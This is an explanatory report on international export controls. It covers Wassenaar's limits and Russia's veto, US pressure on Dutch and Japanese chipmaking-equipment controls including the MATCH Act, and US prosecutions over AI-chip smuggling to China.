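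Many observers linked the two events, but the ministry referred only to "changed political circumstances" in several markets and named no country, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. Privacy International considered the reason unknown and noted that Italy could still approve the individual applications that would now follow. Hacking Team said it expected approvals.

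Wassenaar's rules allowed Italy to grant the licence and to withdraw it. Other members could object through diplomatic channels but could not change either decision. The case differs from the German sale because no competing government had to refuse first. One ministry reached opposite conclusions about the same product within a year, apparently because Italian politics had changed.

### Russia's veto since 2022

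National discretion affects items on the list. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members have also had trouble getting new items onto it.

Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies, according to *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's review of 2023 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Netherlands planned to propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, but its trade minister thought agreement unlikely because Russia might block the proposal. Members had already been discussing emerging technologies for several years, and some of the delay arose because a technology can change before negotiators agree on how to define it.

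Members cannot realistically expel Russia, because the founding text has no procedure for it and the consensus rule would require Russia to vote for its own removal. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that Russia values its seat for the status and for the chance to block proposals that could harm it. Russia can also object that, under the founding text, the arrangement is not supposed to target any state. Members that wanted to cut off Russia's supplies after the invasion of Ukraine had to use sanctions outside Wassenaar.

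Wassenaar members can still agree on less contentious items. In December 2025 they clarified entries on seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain underwater vision and lighting systems, according to the chair's statement. The chair announced no new controls on quantum computers or chipmaking equipment. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes members' failure to agree on several additions that year to a Russian veto. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026.

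### Controls without Russia

Governments got around the veto by writing the blocked controls into their own laws. Between February and October 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway, among others, did this, mostly for quantum computing and semiconductors.

On 6 September 2024 the United States gave other countries a reason to adopt equivalent controls when BIS published a licence exception for 24 technologies. Under the exception, an American firm needs no licence to ship a covered item to a country with an equivalent control on that item, but must apply for one to ship it elsewhere. Eleven countries initially qualified for at least some of the technologies, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The arrangement is plurilateral, meaning that only willing countries take part and countries outside the group cannot block it.

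The EU's common control list drew on decisions taken in the international regimes, so an item that Russia blocked at Wassenaar could also be missing from the EU list. EU countries could adopt national controls, but because goods move freely inside the EU, a firm could send a machine from a country that controlled it to one that didn't and export it from there. In January 2024 the European Commission called for a way to list items that most regime members wanted to control but a few had blocked. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the Commission proposed to use its existing power to amend the list.

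The Commission took this route in September 2025 with an update covering quantum computers, equipment for depositing and etching chip layers, and some advanced computing chips. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, explains that the update combined decisions of the regimes with additional commitments that EU countries had accepted under Wassenaar. The Commission could therefore act on items that EU countries had agreed to in the talks but the full Wassenaar membership had not adopted. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that these items form a separate "500 series" on the EU list.

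The EU did the same in 2026. The Brussels Times reported that the update that added more computing chips also covered equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chip production. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade proposed similar controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing in its *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), alongside the changes that Wassenaar had agreed. They were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to a later version of the notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

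### What the workaround gains and loses

By acting alone, a government mainly gains speed. CSIS estimates that adding a technology to Wassenaar's list can take up to three years, whereas a government acting alone can control it as fast as its own law allows, without giving any rival a vote. The EU has gained less time than individual countries. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), the EU's 2026 update, which also adopted Wassenaar's December 2025 decisions, took effect on 20 November. That was more than eleven months after the Wassenaar plenary, and Russia played no part in the delay.

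The drawback is that fewer countries take part. When the American exception began, the United States and its eleven partners made up 12 of Wassenaar's 42 members. South Korea, one of the world's largest chipmaking countries, was not among them, and neither were India and Turkey. A buyer refused by all twelve could still try firms in the other thirty. This matters little for a machine that only Dutch or Japanese firms make, but much more for equipment with many suppliers.

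The new controls also do not prevent one country from undercutting another. A country needs an equivalent control to qualify for the exception, but it still issues its own licences. It could add quantum computers to its control list and then license a sale to a customer that Washington had refused. Because quantum computers aren't on Wassenaar's list, the duty to report refusals and undercutting would not apply, so the partners would have to warn one another in some other way.

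Industry groups have complained that controls differ from country to country. Finland's main employers' federation blamed the deadlock in Wassenaar for a growing number of uncoordinated national decisions within the EU. The German engineering association VDMA wanted Wassenaar's members to carry out the controls they had discussed, whether or not Russia vetoed them. Some Swedish industry groups went further and called for a separate EU regime.

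A formal new regime would reopen the dispute over China. CSIS reports that European governments worry that its controls would target China explicitly and endanger their trade. The licence exception avoids this dispute because each country can adopt a control without agreeing on whom it targets. But if its partners stop cooperating, the United States may return to extraterritorial controls, which allies like much less.

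### The list as a world standard

Wassenaar's defenders point out that its list influences many governments outside the arrangement. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without joining. The secretariat promotes the list to other governments, and officials from nearly 20 non-member countries attended a technical briefing in 2023. Anyone can read the list online, so a country with few specialists can copy entries negotiated by experts from dozens of governments.

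This common vocabulary helps companies as well as officials, because an exporter can classify a laser once and have a fair idea of how it will be controlled in many countries. Many governments have also built the list into their laws, and CSIS warns that dissolving the arrangement could undermine those laws. SIPRI found no serious effort in 2025 to dismantle any of the export control regimes, which it took as a sign that many states still value them.

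Wassenaar's stated purpose is to prevent build-ups of arms and technology that could destabilise a region, but Brockmann and Héau add that critics tend to judge it by how well it serves one side in a geopolitical contest. Measured against the stated purpose, a broad membership that includes Russia and India is an asset, and faulting the arrangement for failing to restrain China makes less sense.

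These are good reasons to keep the list, but they don't make up for weak licensing. A government that copies the list gains the legal power to refuse exports but may use it as sparingly as the members did with chipmaking equipment around 2000. The standard also loses value as important technologies go missing from it. The EU may partly fill that gap, because some countries copy its list and would adopt the 500 series with the rest of it.

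China is among the countries that borrow from the list. According to Chinese officials cited by The Star, some of the country's own export controls, including those on drones, come from it. China's foreign ministry has nonetheless accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the regimes into "a new COCOM". China held five rounds of talks with Wassenaar, the last in 2008. In 2004 it had applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts missile exports, and the members did not admit it. That may have discouraged it from applying to Wassenaar.

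If China joined Wassenaar, one of the largest suppliers of advanced technology would be committed to the common list, so buyers refused elsewhere would have fewer alternative suppliers. All 42 members, including the United States and Japan, would have to agree to admit it. China could then veto any addition to the list, and the other members would no longer have to report what they sold to China or refused to sell it.

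## Why do allies quarrel over technology controls?

Around 2000, the United States was the only Wassenaar member that worried about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan have since restricted exports of some of that equipment, largely under American pressure. The United States had similar quarrels with its allies during the Cold War, for much the same reasons.

The leading state usually sees a larger threat than its allies do, because it is the target's main military rival. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it. The allies also have more trade to lose. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding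 minerals that their industries need.

A control rarely affects every country's firms equally, so it shifts business from some to others. Each government then has reason to suspect that another chose the restricted goods to win business for its own firms.

A made-up example shows why agreement is hard. Suppose a control on chipmaking machines would cost American firms $2 billion a year and Dutch firms $6 billion. The extra security is worth $10 billion a year to the US government and $3 billion to the Dutch government. The United States would gain a net $8 billion a year and the Netherlands would lose $3 billion, so the Dutch refuse, even though the two countries together would gain $5 billion.

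Washington could pay the Dutch a little over $3 billion a year and still have a large net gain. It could also threaten them with a penalty of more than $3 billion, which would cost Washington less if the threat worked. But if the Dutch come to think that Washington is exaggerating the danger to help its own toolmakers, and now value the control at only $1 billion, the payment or threat has to exceed $5 billion.

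### Britain and the embargo on China

After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States stopped all trade with it. Its allies kept trading with China, but from 1952 they refused to sell it about 200 kinds of goods that they were willing to sell to the Soviet Union. Officials called these extra restrictions the China differential.

The differential became harder to defend after the Korean armistice of 1953. CoCom shortened its list for the Soviet bloc in 1954 but left the China list unchanged, so a Chinese buyer could get many of the forbidden goods through the Soviet Union. Britain had recognised China's communist government in 1950 and wanted the trade for its own exporters and for Hong Kong. The United States had already given up its China trade, so it had nothing more to lose by keeping the allied list long.

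Britain pressed to end the differential and, from 1956, used exceptions more freely. In spring 1957 the United States offered to shorten the China list but wanted to keep part of the differential. Talks in Paris failed, and on 30 May 1957 Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd told Parliament that Britain would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet bloc. Japan and most other members soon did the same. The United States protested but did not punish Britain, and President Eisenhower had privately doubted that the differential was worth the trouble. The American embargo lasted until 1971.

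Britain stayed in CoCom and kept enforcing the list it shared with the other members. The members kept the controls they all thought useful and dropped the ones that mainly Washington wanted. Dropping them did little harm to US security if the goods were reaching China through the Soviet Union anyway.

### The Siberian pipeline

In 1981 West European firms and banks were arranging to help the Soviet Union build a pipeline from western Siberia, in exchange for gas. The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would make Europe depend on Soviet gas and earn Moscow hard currency. After Poland's government declared martial law that December, Reagan barred American firms from supplying the Soviet Union with oil and gas equipment.

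European firms could still build the pipeline's compressor turbines, which used General Electric designs. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms that used American licences, even for contracts they had already signed. These European contracts were legal where the firms had signed them, whereas the sale for which the US later sanctioned Toshiba had broken Japanese law.

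Margaret Thatcher, whose government faced layoffs at British suppliers, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France's foreign minister thought the policy could be "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance". The Europeans also noticed that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain in 1981, and in July 1982 he extended the agreement under which Moscow bought it. The administration replied that buying grain used up Soviet hard currency, while selling gas would earn it. This argument had some logic, but treating grain differently also spared American exporters.

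European governments told their firms to fulfil the contracts. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from obeying the American order, and France ordered the French subsidiary of the American firm Dresser to deliver its compressors. The United States then denied some or all American goods and technology to the firms that delivered. On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced that the allies had agreed on a common approach to East–West trade. France denied having joined any such agreement.

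*Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a judgement that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected". By 1984, the new pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe. Washington may have gained something from the talks that followed, since CoCom's members tightened their controls on computers that year. But the members might have done so without the sanctions.

### How American law reaches a foreign factory

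The main extraterritorial control today is the foreign direct product rule. It can bring a foreign-made item under US export law even if the item contains no American parts. The rule can apply if the item is made directly from certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory, or a major piece of factory equipment, that is itself a product of such technology.

Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes a chip for a Chinese company, using American design software and an etching machine from California. Depending on the chip and the buyer, the factory may need a licence from BIS to send it from Taiwan to China. The researcher Emily Kilcrease, quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, says that virtually no chip can be made without some American tools or design software.

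The United States used the rule in 2020 to stop foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped shipping to it that September. Huawei turned to SMIC, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC had made in China using imported lithography machines. Cutting Huawei off from foreign chipmakers had made these machines more important.

In October 2023 BIS lowered the threshold for American parts in foreign goods from the usual 25 percent to zero for some advanced lithography machines. In December 2024 it added a rule that can cover a machine because it contains a single chip made with American technology, as almost every modern chipmaking machine does. But BIS exempted machines exported from the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies, which it expected to run their own controls.

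No Dutch court has to enforce these rules. They work because BIS can cut a disobedient firm off from American parts, software and customers.

### What the Dutch and Japanese agreed to restrict

The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese chipmakers rely on ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which print finer lines by putting a film of water between the lens and the silicon. Chipmakers can use them to make chips that would normally require EUV by printing a single layer in several passes, but this is slower and causes more defects.

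The United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022 and then asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with controls on ASML's more advanced immersion machines. Neither government named China as the target. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a former Biden administration official as saying that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress".

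The new controls overlapped with the American ones but did not match them. These were the main differences at the end of 2023.

| | US rules | Dutch and Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Listed machines, plus any item under US jurisdiction that is going to an advanced Chinese chip factory | Mainly listed machines, without ASML's older immersion models |
| Buyers | Extra restrictions on Chinese firms on the Entity List | Case-by-case licensing, without adopting the American list |
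| Parts | Restrictions on parts for advanced factories and for Chinese toolmakers | Mainly complete machines |
| Servicing | No American may support an advanced Chinese factory without a licence | Staff of other nationalities could usually continue |

In October 2022, the servicing rule led ASML to tell its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but its Dutch engineers could carry on. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from some Chinese factories altogether.

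The United States and the Netherlands disagreed for about a year over older immersion lithography machines. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they were going to advanced factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both on its own control list, so that ASML would apply to The Hague for licences instead of Washington. The extraterritorial US control led the Dutch to tighten their own, apparently in part to regain authority over licensing.

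### The sales that the differences allowed

Some of the leakage happened because the Japanese controls took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile DUV machines, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in early 2024. ASML said it was working through old Chinese orders while other customers delayed theirs, so stockpiling probably explains only part of the increase.

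In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. This was about 39 percent of the five firms' sales, and 66 percent more than Chinese customers had spent in 2022, the year the main controls began. The committee also found that differences between national rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply.

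Not all of the $38 billion in sales depended on those differences between the governments' rules. Three of the five firms are American, and they were also still legally selling China large amounts of equipment, much of it for less advanced chips. The total is therefore a better measure of how much trade all three governments allowed than of how far the allies undercut Washington. The committee wanted broader bans that covered all of China instead of chosen factories.

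### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the version that Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim sponsored, sets out the following steps:

- Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments list the machines and the Chinese factories to be covered. They start talks with allies that make such machines at once.
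- Each ally has until day 150 to stop licensing the listed machines for anywhere in China. It must also refuse licences to supply the listed factories with other equipment or service what they have.
- On day 150 the departments certify whether each ally has done this. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
- If talks have failed and further delay would harm US security, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to the ally's machines, parts and servicing.

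A countrywide control is easier to enforce than one on selected factories, because officials don't have to work out which factory will end up with the machine. The Senate text exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run. This would help South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips there and have already received American waivers.

The bill targets machines that China cannot yet make well and in large numbers. Under the Senate text, a Chinese machine counts as comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use it as the market leader's. This is a stricter test of foreign availability than the one officials applied to the ball-bearing grinders in 1972, because it covers cost, speed, reliability and precision.

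The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). The substitute text offered to the committee gave allies 240 days, extendable to 300, compared with a maximum of 240 days in the Senate bill. It would have expired after five years (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

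The substitute version of the bill also addressed allies that copy the control list but approve most of the sales. If an ally weakened its controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices", the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no such requirement. Russia's veto in Wassenaar would not matter, because the bill works entirely through national laws.

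The bill's supporters present it mainly as a security measure. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, says the bill aims to close critical gaps in the controls. *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that it would close the gap between American and allied rules.

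Both versions also call for a "level global playing field", and the House substitute forbids any waiver that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to companies in allied countries. American toolmakers have a fair complaint, because they lose orders to foreign firms that face looser rules. But a Dutch official who suspects commercial motives could cite the bill as evidence.

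### The dispute in late 2026

In July 2026 lawmakers moved the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the annual defence bill. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in November after a spy scandal involving the chip industry, when House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

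Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law, although congressional leaders had not published the final package as of 4 December.

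By then negotiators had softened the part on servicing. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but would not face an outright ban. The allies would still have 150 days.

The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill since June. Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the United States should not decide export policy for Dutch companies. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) adds that the government was working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law. Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20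 summit in Miami.

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, quotes EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said the EU's controls were effective and there was no leakage. This may be true if he meant sales that break European rules. The Select Committee objected mostly to sales that those rules permit, which better European enforcement would not stop.

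ASML has called the MATCH Act a terrible idea and argues that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own machines, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The German firm Zeiss, which makes ASML's lenses and mirrors, warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply chains.

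Both companies would lose money under the bill, but ASML's argument could still be right. Huawei is already building a large research centre for lithography machines and has hired former ASML staff. But China had strong reasons to develop its own machines before the MATCH Act, and a wider ban may strengthen those reasons less than ASML suggests. The ban would also deprive Chinese factories of machines and spare parts they use while China develops its own.

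The allies can complain of US inconsistency, much as they did over grain in 1982. While Congress was asking the Dutch to give up sales of DUV machines, the US government was still willing to license some advanced Nvidia AI chips for China.

### Does pressure close gaps?

American pressure has worked best when the foreign firm could not do without American supplies. TSMC needed American equipment to make any advanced chip, so it dropped Huawei. Austria and Finland tightened their rules in the 1980s partly because their industries needed American technology. In the pipeline dispute, European firms already had some of the American parts, and a French firm was licensed to make the critical turbine components, so they were able to finish the work when their governments ordered them to.

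ASML's position is closer to TSMC's. It makes light sources for its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in San Diego, and needs a steady supply of them for new machines and repairs. The House substitute lists DUV light sources among the components that officials should consider controlling, and suggests restricting what foreign firms may do with essential American parts. A European government could order ASML to ignore American law, as Britain and France ordered their firms to do in 1982, but it could not order the San Diego factory to ship the parts.

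Pressure on ASML would therefore probably reduce its sales to China. A control on servicing could even reverse some of the setbacks since 2022, because the machines Chinese factories have already bought need spare parts and adjustment. Under the softened version, American licensing officers would decide whether to allow servicing, and they could approve much of it.

The waiting period is a weakness because it gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. If the $9 billion at risk represents a year of sales, ASML would sell China about $3.7 billion of equipment and services in an ordinary 150 days, and buyers who knew that a ban was coming would try to get more. The Senate bill mentions the danger of stockpiling, but it calls for officials to describe their steps against it only if they extend the deadline. A shorter period would reduce stockpiling but leave less time to reach the agreement that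 the bill describes as the "best and most sustainable path".

### Does pressure drive allies away?

Critics make two predictions: that firms will remove American technology from their products, and that allied governments will enforce controls less willingly.

The usual evidence that strict export controls reduce a country's market share comes from satellites. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, after strict US controls encouraged foreign makers to design satellites without American parts. The controls plausibly contributed to the fall, but the figures don't show by how much. European satellite makers were improving anyway, and the market shrank after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000.

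The threshold for American content affects how easily a firm can escape the controls. Suppose American parts make up 30 percent of a machine's value. Under the 25 percent rule, the maker could escape by replacing a sixth of them with foreign parts of the same value. Under a zero threshold it would have to replace them all, and under the 2024 rule it would also need chips made without American technology. This is probably impossible for a lithography machine today. But a firm that managed it would be free of every American content rule and would have little reason to buy American parts again. Such a change could take a decade, so ASML's continued use of American parts is weak evidence about the long-term risk.

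The evidence that allies enforce less is mixed. In 1982 European governments openly ordered their firms to break the American embargo, but they kept their CoCom controls. The Dutch government adopted stricter controls in 2024 after Washington claimed authority over Dutch machines. Its opposition in 2026 has so far consisted of lobbying, and it has not threatened to withdraw its existing controls.

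Another risk arises in South Korea, where chipmakers have reduced exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Seoul has passed no matching export controls. If a later US administration relaxed its rules in a trade deal with Beijing, South Korean firms could resume those sales without breaking any law at home.

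## How have AI chips been diverted to China?

While the United States argued with its allies over chipmaking machines, smugglers took finished AI chips to China through Southeast Asia. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and server makers such as Super Micro, also in California, install them, usually eight to a machine. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a BIS licence to send the more powerful models to China, but for most of that time they could send them to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without one.

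EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but others deny the charges, and in one case a judge excluded key evidence. Much of the public detail is therefore still unproven.

### The usual route

Prosecutors describe a similar route in each case. A company that looks like a plausible customer orders the chips and names as the end user either itself or a firm in a country where the export needs no licence. The chips go to a transit country, usually in Southeast Asia, where someone repacks or relabels them and sends them on to China. Nobody applies for a licence, so no official reviews the deal before the chips leave. Richard Mueller's companies moved computers towards the Soviet Union in a similar way in 1983.

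| Case | Sum that prosecutors give | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, Florida | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Houston, Texas | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two men pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
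| Orders in the name of Thai firms | $170 million for the first order, which failed | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | $300 million for the whole scheme | Charges announced in October 2026 |

The Tampa defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never sold any property. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement officers stopped two more exports, the first of ten supercomputers and the second of 50 newer chips.

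The facts are best established in the Houston case, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes how Hsu and others falsified shipping papers for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and received more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors also accuse Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious brand. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of helping to organise inspections of the relabelled goods and discussing false explanations to give US authorities.

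The Wire China reports that Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty. It also points out that on the day prosecutors announced the case, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the same model as many of the chips involved. Hsu had still lied to customs, but the government's decision makes it harder to judge how much damage the smuggling did.

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, quotes the US attorney in Houston, who called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". A fine can hardly deter such a company, just as it would not have deterred a small go-between in the Toshiba sale. The gap in firm incentives is at its widest here because the seller had no other business to protect. Hsu himself faced up to ten years in prison.

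Dennis adds up all the cases in the table except the Thai one and gets about $974 million. This total summarizes the charges fairly, but it is a poor guide to the amount of smuggling because it combines servers that prosecutors say reached China, chips that smugglers only tried to export, the value of an entire scheme and, in the Tampa case, payments.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, was a board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker. The indictment does not name Super Micro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns its staff.

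The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, order servers as if for the firm's own use. The department says that Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to Company-1 through its Taiwan site, and that Company-1 had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to buyers in China.

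Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege, but have yet to prove in court, that at least $510 million of these servers went to China in the few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. They have given no figure for any other period, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. Prosecutors presumably believe that much more of it went to China, since they describe Company-1 as a pass-through.

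The charging papers give no total number of chips. The failed Thai order was for 750 servers at about $170 million, or $227,000 each, and servers with newer chips might cost $500,000. At those prices, $510 million would buy about 1,000 to 2,250 servers with eight chips each, or 8,000 to 18,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 88,000 chips.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that they put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

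In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at dummies, non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. That December a Commerce Department officer also came to check. According to prosecutors, Sun and another broker had prepared some of the same dummies by swapping labels and serial numbers, and security cameras recorded them doing it. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

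If prosecutors are right about the dummies, inspectors can't reliably confirm where a computer is by counting boxes and reading serial numbers, let alone how it is used. They would have to see the machines running, and a buyer who claims new servers are in storage has an excuse for not switching them on.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November and says Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is due in September 2027.

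Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what the other two men knew or did. Liaw denies the charges, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is in Taiwan, beyond the American court's reach. Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1 or the Chinese customers.

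Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company. His account is consistent with the indictment, in which the defendants misled compliance staff, among others. Super Micro cut ties with the men, and its independent directors hired outside lawyers to investigate. Still, the company received the revenue from the sales. Assuming a 10 percent gross margin for illustration, the $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1 would have earned it $250 million in gross profit.

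The case therefore shows that the problem of firm incentives lies partly inside the firm. At Kongsberg, a division under threat of closure took orders that endangered its parent company. At Super Micro, if the charges are true, people responsible for sales got around colleagues whose job was to stop improper sales. A larger compliance department would help only if sales executives could not overrule or mislead it.

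### An order that failed

Two companies asked difficult questions in the Thai case. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English ordered the 750 servers in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English allegedly signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China and paid a deposit of more than $20 million.

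In January 2024, before a compliance review, English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the list. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. The sale fell through, as did an order for 500 more servers in the name of a second Thai company.

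CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the charges show its "due diligence process works well". The process does seem to have worked here, even against a customer willing to put down $20 million. But these buyers carelessly introduced a Chinese firm into the correspondence themselves, and we can't tell from this case how many better-prepared buyers got through.

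CRN's headline links the failed order to Super Micro's servers. If Super Micro was the seller, it rejected a doubtful $170 million order in early 2024 but supplied Company-1 with $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The obvious difference is that, according to prosecutors, a board member and a general manager of the seller helped Company-1.

### Cases in Taiwan and Singapore

American prosecutors can't easily reach people who handle the goods abroad, so enforcement depends heavily on the transit countries. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port city, indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, one of its most powerful chips. According to EconoTimes, 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. At eight chips each, that would be about 600 chips, far fewer than in the Super Micro case. The indictment matters more as a sign that a transit country is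 willing to prosecute.

In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the servers. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister said they might contain Nvidia chips. Such fraud is a crime in Singapore whether or not the shipments broke American export law.

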